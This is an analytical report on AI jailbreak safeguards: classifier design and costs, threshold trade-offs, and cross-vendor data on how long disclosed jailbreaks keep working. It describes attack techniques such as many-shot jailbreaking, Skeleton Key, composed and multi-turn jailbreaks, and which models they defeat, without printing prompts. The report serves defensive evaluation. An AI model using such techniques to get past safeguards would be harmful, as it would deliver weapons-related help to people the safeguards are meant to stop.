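Rapid response improves a classifier that already exists. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic builds one from scratch, without waiting for attackers to supply examples. The "constitution" is a policy in ordinary language that lists the kinds of content the classifier should allow and block. The policy on chemical weapons, for example, allows explanations of high-school chemistry but blocks help with buying restricted chemicals. The researchers found that listing what is allowed is important for limiting wrongful refusals.

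The policy becomes a classifier in four steps:

1. A language model without safety training writes requests covering every category in the policy, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any accidental refusals.
2. Software multiplies these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and applying known jailbreak techniques. A separate process has a model invent further attacks.
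3. The researchers add a large pool of harmless requests and answers, written by contractors and not taken from customers.
4. They train two classifiers on all of this, one to check requests and one to check answers.

The classifier that checks answers has to work while the model is still writing, because users expect to see text as it appears. After each token it estimates the chance that the complete answer will turn out to be harmful, and it stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. Its training minimises

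$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \sum_{T'=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}\big(y,\; p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'})\big).$$

$y$ is 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 if not, and $p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'})$ is the classifier's estimate of the probability that it is harmful, after the first $T'$ of $T$ tokens. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}$ grows as the estimate gets further from $y$. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$, with weight $\lambda$, keeps the classifier good at its original task of predicting text.

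Many harmful answers begin with a harmless sentence, and the formula penalises the classifier for rating that sentence as safe. To address this, the researchers gradually replaced each estimate, over the course of training, with the highest estimate so far in the answer. A late alarm then counts as much as an early one, as it does in use, where one alarm ends the answer.

A classifier made this way covers only the subjects its policy lists, so to cover a new one, the vendor edits the policy and repeats the process. Anthropic states that its protections in this area do not aim to stop harms unrelated to those weapons, or jailbreaks that are not universal. A classifier for chemical weapons would therefore not stop someone from using a cross-vendor jailbreak to get racist material.

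### How well the 2025 classifiers worked

Anthropic tested an early version by offering up to $15,000 for a single method that would get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It invited 405 testers from 800 applicants, and about 183 took an active part. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the testers spent 4,720 hours, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417.

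An AI judge compared each answer with those of a model without safeguards. None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail of that model's answers. When the judge required similar detail, no tester answered more than six questions, even across all of their reports. None of the successful reports used many-shot jailbreaking. The researchers believe that many of the higher-scoring answers exploited weaknesses in the grading and were much less useful than their scores suggest.

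But this version would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so no vendor could have released it. For the next version, the researchers expanded the list of allowed content, reset the thresholds and based the classifiers on a smaller model. They ran automated tests with jailbreak techniques that were not in its training data. The attempts succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet with refusal training alone and less than 5% of the time with the classifiers added.

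The improved classifiers increased the share of ordinary conversations refused by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in the sample of 5,000. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. Running the classifiers added 23.7% to the model's computing cost, a large expense for a company serving millions of people.

People also attacked a related version in a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report, 339 testers got past the classifiers on the first question and four answered all eight. Those four took 50 hours on average, and none took less than 33. After answering seven questions, a tester needed at least three more hours for the last. Anthropic's later summary of its bounty testing mentions only one universal jailbreak, perhaps because some testers used different methods for different questions.

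The answers that passed in the challenge contained less than an unprotected model's answers. Their average scores across the eight questions add up to about 70% of the unprotected model's total. The jailbreaks may have been capable of more, since the testers moved on as soon as an answer passed.

### Missed attacks and wrongly blocked requests

A classifier scores each request, and the vendor chooses the score at which to block. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a vendor receives a million requests a day and 100 of them are attempts to get help with a weapon.

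| Block at a score above | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocked requests that were attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 70 | 30 | 100 (0.01%) | 41% |
| 0.5 | 90 | 10 | 1,000 (0.1%) | 8% |
| 0.1 | 99 | 1 | 20,000 (2%) | 0.5% |

The last column follows from the formula

$$\text{share} = \frac{c\,b}{c\,b + f\,(1-b)},$$

where $b$ is the base rate of attacks (here 1 in 10,000), $c$ is the share of attacks that the classifier catches and $f$ is the share of harmless requests that it blocks. Because attacks are so rare, even a small $f$ means that most blocked users have done nothing wrong.

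Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 blocks 45 more harmless requests for each extra attack caught. Lowering it again to 0.1 blocks about 2,100 more for each extra attack. The right threshold depends on how much harm a missed attack could do, so a vendor might reasonably choose 0.1 for biological weapons and 0.9 for insults.

The stricter threshold looks better when attackers keep trying. If each try were independent, someone who tried ten times would get through at least once 65% of the time at a threshold of 0.5, and about 10% of the time at 0.1. In practice, a run of blocked requests from one account should also alert the vendor.

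Anthropic moved along this scale in its handling of biology in Claude Fable 5. At launch, it blocked almost all biology requests and sent them to a weaker model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months. The company then spent several weeks rewriting the policy with advice from experts, generating new training data and retraining the classifier. In its tests, biology requests diverted to the weaker model fell by about 85%. Anthropic checked that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on dangerous content, but it did not publish how many attacks either version missed, so outsiders cannot tell whether the new one misses more.

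A vendor can also reduce wrongful blocks by relaxing its rules on what the model may do. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer wrongful blocks in cybersecurity, but part of that drop comes from a more permissive policy rather than a more accurate classifier. The company now lets the model look for software vulnerabilities, though it still does not let it write code to exploit them.

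### Cheaper classifiers

Most requests are plainly harmless, so a vendor can save money by checking every request quickly and examining only the suspicious ones closely. This can also stop more attacks while blocking fewer harmless requests. In the invented example, suppose the vendor uses the 0.1 threshold only to select requests for a second, better classifier, which then reads about 20,000 requests instead of a million. If it catches 95% of the attacks among them and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest, the system stops 94 attacks and blocks 200 harmless requests, compared with 90 and 1,000 for the single classifier at the 0.5 threshold.

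*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic built such a system in stages. Anthropic first replaced the separate classifiers for requests and answers with one that reads each answer together with the request, since the harm in an answer may be visible only in context. This made the system harder to beat but increased the computation it needed by half. Anthropic then put a smaller classifier in front, which passed about 10% of traffic on to the larger one.

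The largest reduction in computing came from replacing that first classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to the internal numbers the model already computes as it writes. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, the researchers estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to block it.

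The probe's training also addresses the problem of harmful answers that begin harmlessly. The researchers weighted each token's contribution to the training according to how strongly the probe suspected harm at that point:

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}.$$

Here $\bar z_t$ is the probe's harm score at token $t$, averaged over the last 16 tokens so that one odd word cannot trigger a block, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the weight concentrates on the highest-scoring tokens. A harmless opening gets almost no weight, so training does not push the probe to score it as harmful. Removing either the averaging or the weighting made the probe easier to evade.

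Paid testers tried to get each version to answer eight weapons-related questions. The researchers counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it led the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | High-risk jailbreaks found | Test queries | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
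| One classifier for request and answer | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system clearly costs less. Anthropic says it adds about 1% to the cost of running the model, down from 23.7%. The gain in security is less certain because testers found so few jailbreaks. If the final system were no better than the older design, testers would be expected to find about four high-risk jailbreaks in 198,000 queries, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. The versions are also hard to compare because they protected different Claude models, and the researchers changed the questions and rewards partway through.

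Anthropic describes the final refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the 2025 figure of 0.38%. But Cunningham and colleagues measured a refusal rate of 0.073% for the older design in this comparison, which makes the drop about a third. Two of the intermediate versions refused fewer requests than the final one.

None of the paid testers found a universal jailbreak for the final system. Layered defences can still be beaten, though. Expert testers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for an earlier version, with substantial effort and automated tools.

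### Instructions, retraining and monitoring

Businesses that build products on another company's model cannot retrain it, but they can change its standing instructions the same day. After finding Skeleton Key, Microsoft advised its customers to tell the model to resist attempts to undermine its safety rules. In one test, a warning used by Anthropic cut the success rate of many-shot jailbreaking from 61% to 2%. In the rapid response experiment, the protective text sometimes worked better against altered attacks than against the originals, probably because a general warning does not depend on an attack's particular wording.

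This repair protects a business from its own users, but it does nothing against an attacker who uses the API directly and writes the system prompt. Each operator also has to make the change, so a good warning may take a long time to reach every product built on the same model.

Retraining the model is slower because the vendor has to check that the new version still does everything else well. Sharma and colleagues' results suggest that refusal training on its own does little against people determined to get around it. They tried a sample of prompts written by paid testers on several systems. A model without safety training gave harmful answers to about 16%, and the same model with refusal training to about 14%. Adding a classifier on requests reduced this to 2%, and adding one on answers as well reduced it to 0.5%. The first two figures are low partly because many testers had changed the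 meaning of the questions to get past the classifiers. Ackerman and Panickssery got much better results from retraining against one jailbreak, though on a small model and with short attacks.

Account monitoring leaves the model unchanged. A classifier that reviews conversations afterwards can be larger and slower than one that runs while the model is answering. Monitoring can also find the new jailbreaks that a rapid response would start from. Anthropic expects someone without expertise would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a weapon, which gives monitoring a chance to detect the attempt. The company concedes that its protection is weaker where a few answers would be enough.

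Monitoring also depends on having records, and some business customers pay for arrangements in which the vendor keeps none of their data. Anthropic plans to introduce a system in late 2026 that stores the records on infrastructure the customer controls. Until then, eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 without any data retention. Anthropic also exempts some vetted organisations from its live classifiers. It hires outside firms to search public forums and black markets for leaked access keys, particularly those belonging to the exempt organisations.

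### Why a repair stays with one vendor

Almost none of these repairs protects another company's users. Vendors keep their classifiers private, and Sharma and colleagues left some details out of their paper so as not to help attackers. Competing vendors have therefore built similar systems separately. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes Google's version, which also starts with a probe and sends uncertain cases to a language model that needs more compute. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI first uses a lightweight classifier to detect whether a conversation concerns a dangerous subject such as biology, then examines the flagged conversations more closely.

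Probes take the least compute of these defences but are the hardest to transfer between models, because each one reads the internal numbers of a particular model. Anthropic's probe for Claude Sonnet 4.5 would not work on Gemini, and Anthropic would have to train a new one for a new Claude model. A separate classifier reads text, so it could in principle guard any company's model, as Llama Guard 2 did for three companies' models in the rapid response experiment.

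Vendors also disagree on what to block. Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into four groups, from prohibited uses such as writing ransomware to harmless ones such as fixing known flaws. It blocks the prohibited group and, for now, most professional security testing. A competitor with different customers might allow that testing, in which case Anthropic's classifier would block much of the competitor's ordinary business.

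Open models are harder to protect, because whoever runs one can leave out any classifier the vendor published with it. If a jailbreak works on both a commercial model and an open one, a new filter can protect the commercial product within days but leave the open model as exposed as before.

Many businesses use models through a cloud company, which can add its own filter whatever the vendor does. Microsoft turns on its Prompt Shields filter by default for the models it hosts as a service in Azure's catalogue. When it updated the filter against Skeleton Key, it could protect customers using models from several vendors, including any models not yet repaired. The update did not protect the same models on other clouds or on customers' own computers.

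Customers can also adjust how readily Prompt Shields acts. Microsoft recommends the strictest setting, but a business might choose a looser one if its users complain about blocked requests. Two customers running the same model on the same cloud may therefore have different protection.

### What vendors could share

Vendors could probably help each other most by sharing a few working examples of a jailbreak, without handing over a model or a classifier. Peng and colleagues got most of their improvement from a single example of each type of jailbreak, and each recipient could generate its own imitations. Examples would also suit the private warnings that vendors already exchange, because a short message is easier to protect than a large file.

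The written policy is even safer to share because it describes categories and contains no attacks. Anthropic has published its chemical weapons policy and its four groups of cybersecurity requests. Another vendor could adapt them, generate examples with its own models and train a classifier for its own product. Sharma and colleagues note that the resulting data can be used to build different kinds of safeguard, including probes. Sharing the data would save the recipient more work, but the data contains attacks and harmful answers, so leaking it would do far more damage than leaking the policy.

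Vendors could also pool the harmless requests that their classifiers wrongly block. This shared test set would let them compare how much inconvenience their repairs cause, which they now measure on different samples of traffic and report in different ways. It would also help attackers somewhat, by showing roughly where each company's classifiers start to block requests.

An openly published classifier would help small vendors most directly, and Llama Guard already gives them a starting point. But attackers can also download it and test new prompts against it as often as they like without anyone noticing. A vendor that retrains the classifier privately on recent examples, as Peng and colleagues did, would keep some of the benefit of secrecy.

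## How long disclosed jailbreaks kept working

A vendor can truthfully say that it has fixed a jailbreak while people are still using a reworded version of it on the same model. The answer to "how long did it work?" depends on what "it" is:

- the exact prompt, which is the text that the finder reported or published;
- the technique, which covers every rewording that relies on the same idea;
- the underlying weakness, which is the property of the model that the technique exploits, such as its tendency to learn from examples in a prompt.

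On any one model, these normally end in that order:

$$T_{\text{prompt}} \le T_{\text{technique}} \le T_{\text{weakness}},$$

where each $T$ is the time from disclosure until the prompt or technique stops working, or until the weakness disappears. A working prompt is one instance of the technique, and the technique needs the weakness. If an old prompt still works in a retest, the technique and the weakness have survived too. If it fails, only the prompt is known to be dead.

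A filter that recognises one published many-shot jailbreaking prompt would stop that prompt but not the technique, because Anthropic's researchers found that the attack still worked when they changed the format of the examples. The weakness may be permanent, since vendors want their models to learn from examples. A vendor can still block the technique by placing a good classifier around the model, but the model itself remains vulnerable.

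*Fixed and adaptive attacks.* *aiXamine* (2026), which compares models' safety, security and privacy, gives a rough idea of how much the lifespan of a prompt can differ from that of a technique. One of its tests uses a fixed set of attacks called Jailbroken, apparently after the 2023 paper by Wei and colleagues. Another uses PAIR, an automated attack that rewrites its prompt based on the model's answers. Scores run from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning more resistance.

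| Model | Fixed attacks (Jailbroken) | Adaptive attack (PAIR) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84 | 5 |
| GPT-5 | 99 | 75 |
| Claude 3.5 | 99 | 41 |
| Claude 4.5 | 100 | 96 |
| Grok 3 | 68 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 | 99 | 38 |
| Gemini 3 | 95 | 20 |

Gemini 3 and Grok 4.1 did almost as well as Claude 4.5 on the fixed attacks and far worse on PAIR, the adaptive one. Part of the gap exists because PAIR gets several tries at each request. But a buyer who saw only the left-hand column would conclude that most of these models had solved the problem of jailbreaks.

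### Old models that stay in use

Vendors usually keep older models on sale after releasing a new one, because businesses have built products on them. A jailbreak then lasts until the last vulnerable model is either repaired or gone. For a group of models, that date is

$$\max_m \, \min(f_m, e_m),$$

where $f_m$ is the date on which the vendor repairs model $m$ and $e_m$ is the date on which it withdraws the model. Suppose that a vendor repairs its newest model 10 days after a report, leaves the previous one alone and withdraws it after 400 days. The jailbreak lasts 400 days, although the vendor reacted within a fortnight.

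Old models lengthen all three durations. The exact prompt keeps working on them, attackers can use them to practise rewording, and they don't benefit from improvements in a new model's training. Some newer safeguards don't carry over either. According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI trains its activation classifiers separately for each model. These classifiers read a model's internal numbers, much as Anthropic's probes do. OpenAI added them to Sol and Terra, the two larger GPT-5.6 models, but not to Luna, the smallest.

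The developer of an open model can't repair or withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test*, an evaluation of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, warns that once somebody shares a fixed attack text for such a model, people can misuse the model indefinitely.

### One prompt on 23 models

The best record of how long an exact prompt keeps working comes from the cross-vendor jailbreak that Barton-Cooper built at MATS in September 2025. He later ran it, unchanged, on 23 models from seven vendors: Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Moonshot AI, SpaceXAI and Z.ai. The test did not include OpenAI's models.

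He used 179 harmful requests about cyberattacks and about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. He sent each model every request twice, once plainly and once inside the jailbreak. Where the vendor allowed it, he ran each model with reasoning off (or at its minimum) and with reasoning on high. Reasoning is the text a model writes before it answers.

Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, scored each harmful answer from 0 to 1 for how specific and convincing it was. Only a 1 counted as a success. An answer with most of the dangerous detail could count as a failure, so the rates below probably understate how much help the models gave.

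| Vendor | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 100% | Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 5: 0% |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick: about 100% | Muse Spark 1.1: 0% |
| DeepSeek | R1-0528: about 100% | V4 Pro: about 100% |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5: 99.4%, or 23.5% with reasoning | Kimi K3: about 20%, or 0% with reasoning |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: about 96% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: roughly 30% |
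| SpaceXAI | Grok 4: among the easiest to jailbreak in late 2025 | Grok 4.5: one partly complete harmful answer |

The 30% for Gemini 3.1 Pro is an estimate from Barton-Cooper's figures by subject. The model answered 26 of the 29 cyberattack requests with reasoning off and 19 with it on, an average of 78%. That was 57 percentage points above its rate on the other subjects, so that rate must have been about 20%.

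All the vendors except DeepSeek did better with their later models, but they seem to have done so in different ways. Anthropic's newer models gave no successful answers at all. The API returned empty responses to about half of the requests to Opus and Sonnet, which suggests that a classifier stopped them. It returned none for Haiku 4.5, which still scored 0%, so refusal training may have been enough for that model. (An empty response is an imperfect sign, since a vendor can also replace a blocked answer with a short refusal.)

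Meta's result depended more on blocking. Its API blocked 114 of the 179 jailbreak attempts on Muse Spark 1.1 with reasoning off and all 179 with reasoning on. Llama 4 Maverick, which had no such protection, complied almost every time. Llama 4 is an open model, so Meta's improvement doesn't protect anyone still running it.

On SpaceXAI's models, a filter blocked between 30% and 41% of plain requests before they reached the model. With the jailbreak, every request got through the filter, but the newer models then refused nearly all of them. Barton-Cooper noticed a new warning flag for biological risk in Grok's visible reasoning, just before it refused. He suspects that SpaceXAI added safeguards to models that were already on sale, which would be a rare case of a vendor reducing how long the jailbreak worked on old models. Grok 4.1 Fast still gave at least one answer that earned the full score.

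Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro remained the clearest failure among closed models. Gemini 3.5 Flash did better but also gave several fully harmful answers with reasoning off. Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2 was more resistant than the older open models but also gave at least one fully harmful answer.

Reasoning cut the jailbreak's success rate on both Kimi models and on Gemini 3 and 3.1. Kimi K3 identified the prompt as a jailbreak attempt in at least 86% of its reasoning texts. Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, seems to have accepted the jailbreak at once and used its reasoning to write more detailed harmful answers. A business that turns reasoning off to save money may therefore make an old jailbreak work again on a model that would otherwise have resisted it.

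A known jailbreak can also make a model more likely to refuse. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 15 of the 179 requests when Barton-Cooper sent them plainly, usually remarking that the information was public. It answered none when the requests were inside the jailbreak, most likely because the prompt itself had become a warning sign.

### Which parts of the prompt mattered

Barton-Cooper also removed one part of the prompt at a time to find out which of its six parts made it effective. Other researchers had already published every technique he used, so only the combination was new.

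Removing the most important part of the prompt cut its success rate by 98 percentage points on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The same change cut it by 49 points on Gemini 2.5 Pro, where the prompt still worked on 47% of requests. One of the six parts made no difference on any model. Each of the other five mattered a great deal on at least one model, but the models affected differed from part to part.

If a vendor trained its model to recognise only the part that matters most to that model, the same fix could do little for a competitor's model. An attacker could also reword the prompt to drop that part and keep most of the effect on some models. Barton-Cooper ran this experiment only with reasoning off and did not repeat it on the newest models, so it does not explain why those models resist.

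### Limits of the MATS results

Each rate comes from a single run. With 0 successes in 179 requests, the true success rate could still be as high as 1.7% at 95% confidence. At that rate, 100 independent tries would have about an 82% chance of at least one success. The newer Claude models' 0% is a very good result, but it does not show that the prompt can never work on them.

One Claude model judged all the answers, including those from other Claude models. Barton-Cooper had a coding agent check that every configuration with any successes contained at least one clear and complete harmful answer. This confirms the jailbreak worked on those models but doesn't measure how often the judge was wrong.

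The prompt is also unpublished, so outsiders cannot easily repeat the test. Secrecy may have helped it last longer on Gemini and DeepSeek's models than a famous prompt would have, because it reached only the vendors that Barton-Cooper contacted. When thousands of people copy a prompt, every vendor gets examples to block.

### New combinations of old techniques

FAR.AI's July 2026 audit comes closer to measuring how long a technique keeps working. Timm and colleagues collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from published papers, code repositories and public forums. They expected the original public prompts to do poorly because vendors block widely shared texts, so they wrote a new version of each that kept the underlying idea. Their expectation is informed, but they did not test it by measuring how often the originals still worked.

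Software combined the building blocks at random into 1,000 jailbreaks, and an experienced tester combined them into the 500 described at the start of this report. To save money, the researchers filtered the candidates in three stages, separately for each model and each of the five subjects. A jailbreak first had to succeed on at least 4 of 8 requests, then on half of 24 new ones. Those that passed were tested on all 72 requests on the subject and needed 54 successes to meet the 75% threshold.

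| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random | Universal, of 500 by the tester |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Grok 4.5 resisted Barton-Cooper's September 2025 prompt almost completely, yet 77% of the tester's jailbreaks were universal on it. Both tests took place in mid-2026 and used API access and the same five subjects. Anyone who had retested only that prompt would have concluded that SpaceXAI had solved its problem, but a person with modest skill could still assemble a working jailbreak from public ideas.

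Grok 4.5 resisted universal jailbreaks better than Grok 4.3 only on biological weapons. On the other four subjects, it had at least as many, and the random search found more overall. This fits the biological warning flag that Barton-Cooper saw in Grok's reasoning. SpaceXAI seems to have improved its defences on biological weapons and left the techniques working on the other subjects. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports a cost of $24 to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in the cyberattack category.

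Anthropic's and OpenAI's previous models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also had no universal jailbreaks in either search. A year earlier, FAR.AI had found critical weaknesses in the safeguards of both vendors' flagship models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, and worked with the companies to reduce them, according to its newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025). The 2025 and 2026 tests differed, so they don't measure the improvement exactly. But Timm and colleagues attribute the strength of the best safeguards to more than a year of repeated testing and repair, and the change in their own results is consistent with that.

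Finding no universal jailbreaks in a search of this size does not rule them out. If none of 1,000 random jailbreaks is universal, the true share could still be as high as 0.3%. The building blocks allow more than 100 million combinations, so 0.3% would be at least 300,000 universal jailbreaks. The audit also excluded all methods that adjust their prompts based on the target's responses, which the researchers consider especially effective against the strongest models. One of these is Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in February 2026. AISI describes it as an automated way to produce universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

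### Jailbreaks spread over several messages

Blocking an exact text is least effective against a jailbreak with no fixed wording. In tests reported in 2026, researchers at Cisco, a networking and security company, adjusted each message to the chatbot's previous answer. According to Infosecurity Magazine, they tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, xAI and others, and no model was completely safe.

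Constantin (July 2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, reports that Cisco researchers got information about biological weapons out of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation. Success rates reached 88%.

The 88% figure is the highest rate, not the average, and the press accounts don't include rates for each vendor. They also don't include how many of the requests the models would have answered without a jailbreak. Barton-Cooper found that models from several vendors answer some weapons questions when asked plainly. The figure is also hard to interpret without knowing what kind of biological information the models gave, which could range from textbook facts to laboratory instructions.

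Even so, Cisco's result qualifies the audit's. Timm and colleagues sent each jailbreak as a single message, sometimes followed by a fixed second one, and found nothing that worked reliably on Claude or GPT. Cisco's testers could respond to refusals, as a real attacker would. Skeleton Key already needed more than one message in 2024, so if Cisco's findings hold up, techniques of this kind still work, at least in part, after two years of repairs at every large vendor.

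Cisco also found that Grok became much more vulnerable with reasoning switched on. Barton-Cooper found that reasoning helped most models but not the earlier Grok models, so the two results agree that it didn't help Grok. Neither supports a general rule that reasoning makes jailbreaks stop working sooner.

### How long an expert needs to find another

AISI has the longest public record of how soon people find a new jailbreak after a vendor blocks one. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, AISI said it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. The jailbroken models' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

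The effort had grown, however. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart, both tested on requests about biological misuse:

- On the earlier one, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a weakness that was already public.
- On the later one, an expert needed more than 7 hours and had to invent a new universal jailbreak.

The difference is about fortyfold. A publicly known attack still worked on the earlier system but had apparently stopped working on the later one, although someone could still find another attack that worked.

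In the same report, AISI warns against generalising from this pair. It found that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some very recent systems, and that defences against biological misuse were usually much stronger than those for other subjects. The differences between systems came mainly from how much effort companies had put into defences and which of their models they chose to protect. AISI's Davies reports that a model's general ability explains only about 10% of the variation in its resistance to jailbreaks ($R^2 = 0.097$), so a newer, more capable model is not automatically safer.

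Expert time matters because it determines how much a fast repair is worth. Suppose that a vendor takes $R$ days to repair each jailbreak, and that a determined expert starts looking for a new one as soon as the old one fails and finds it in $F$ days. Over a long period, the expert has a working jailbreak for a share of the time equal to

$$\frac{R}{R+F}.$$

If a repair takes five days, which is within the 1 to 10 days that Anthropic gives for adjusting a classifier, and an expert needs one working day to find a replacement jailbreak, the vendor is exposed 83% of the time. If finding a replacement takes 20 days, the share falls to 20%. The formula ignores account bans. It also assumes that the vendor learns of each jailbreak immediately, which understates exposure if the expert keeps the jailbreak secret. Still, it shows why a vendor that repairs every reported jailbreak within a week may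 be exposed to its best attackers most of the time.

### GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI's flagship model of July 2026 is the best-documented recent example. AISI tested its safeguards in several rounds before launch and, according to OpenAI, found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round, often within hours. Some worked on long tasks that the model carried out on its own, such as searching for vulnerabilities and writing code to exploit them, without appearing to reduce its abilities.

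OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks that AISI had reported by the launch on 9 July. Those prompts stopped working, but AISI did not think the underlying techniques had, and it expects further testing to find similar jailbreaks.

Unlike ordinary attackers, AISI's testers could read the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitor and the exact wording of its policy, and they learned immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. An attacker without that access would probably need much longer. The testers' time is therefore not comparable with the 7 hours in the 2025 biological test, and it doesn't show that safeguards got worse.

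This access to the model's defences, and the freedom to adapt, may also explain why AISI's experts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol while FAR.AI's 1,500 fixed combinations of public jailbreak parts failed days after the launch.

OpenAI got a similar before-and-after result from its own automated search for universal jailbreaks, which used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, on one high-end AI chip. With the best jailbreak it found, an attacker could complete 10% of the tasks in CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity problems, despite the safeguards. After further repairs, the rate fell to 0%. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. The jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability, so protection depended on the safeguards around the model continuing to catch it.

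The model's trained resistance seems to have changed little. When OpenAI tested its models against multi-message jailbreaks without classifiers and other outside safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5. OpenAI calls these results directional, not definitive. If they are right, the improvement between the two versions came mostly from safeguards outside the model.

### Dates for the best-known cases

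For most disclosed jailbreaks, the public record contains little beyond the announcement. The table gives the dates that the evidence supports. A blank means that none of the tests discussed here provides a date, so it doesn't show whether the jailbreak kept working.

| Case | Disclosed | Last shown working | First shown blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many-shot jailbreaking | 2 April 2024 | 2025, on Llama 3.1 8B | April 2024, in Anthropic's test on Claude 2.0 (61% cut to 2%) |
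| Skeleton Key | June 2024 | Second half of 2024, in the rapid response experiment | June 2024, on models Microsoft manages in Azure, by its own account |
| Policy Puppetry | 24 April 2025 | April 2025, in HiddenLayer's announcement | |
| Kuszmar's jailbreak | 25 April 2025 | Later retest on Claude, by his own account | |
| Harmful requests in verse | November 2025 | November 2025 | |
| Barton-Cooper's prompt | To vendors from September 2025; results published about a year later | Mid-2026, on Kimi K3 with reasoning off | By mid-2026, on newer Claude models and Muse Spark 1.1 |
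| Amazon's method on Claude Fable 5 | 12 June 2026 | June 2026 | 1 July 2026, in over 99% of cases, by Anthropic's account |
| AISI's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | Before launch | By 9 July 2026, for the specific jailbreaks reported |

The two right-hand columns often refer to different models, so the gap between them doesn't show how long a fix took. Many-shot jailbreaking, for example, was blocked on one model in 2024 and still worked on another in 2025. An accurate table for a cross-vendor jailbreak would need a row for every model, and only Barton-Cooper's results come close to providing the data for such a table.

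Evidence is thinnest for two of the three best-known jailbreaks, Skeleton Key and Policy Puppetry. The latest evidence for Skeleton Key is the experiment by Peng and colleagues. The latest for Policy Puppetry is HiddenLayer's own announcement, since the later paper that used the jailbreak as a baseline did not retest the same models. The exact prompts have probably stopped working on the strongest current models, given that vendors block widely shared texts and that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 1,500 newer combinations. This inference is much weaker for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and open models.

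Both jailbreaks relied on models not reliably distinguishing who may set their rules, and that weakness has lasted longer. In July 2026, two years after Microsoft described Skeleton Key, Timm and colleagues were still advising developers to train their models so that a user's instructions cannot switch off safety behaviour.

Amazon's method has the only well-dated interval in the table, 19 days from suspension to a repaired product. It is a poor guide to how long the other jailbreaks worked, because Fable 5 was offline during Anthropic's repair and nobody could use the method. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it. That may well be true of the specific prompt reported, but vendors rarely publish when they made the repair, which models it covers or how a later retest went.

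## Whether using several developers' models limits the exposure

Some jailbreaks keep working on one vendor's models long after another vendor has blocked them. A business could therefore buy models from several vendors, so that a single jailbreak is unlikely to affect all of them. How much this helps depends on how many of the models must fail before harm follows, and on how often they fail together because of a shared weakness, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

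### How many models have to fail

Businesses can combine models in at least five ways.

| Arrangement | How it works | Models that must fail |
|---|---|---|
| Separate agents | Each agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools) runs on one vendor's model | One for some harm, all for every agent to be exposed |
| Router | Software picks a model for each request | One, the model that the router picks |
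| Backup | A second model takes over when the first is unavailable | All for the service to stop, one for a harmful answer |
| Checker | A second vendor's model reviews the first model's answers and can block them | Both |
| Majority vote | Three models decide separately, and the system does what at least two of them decide | Most (two of three) |

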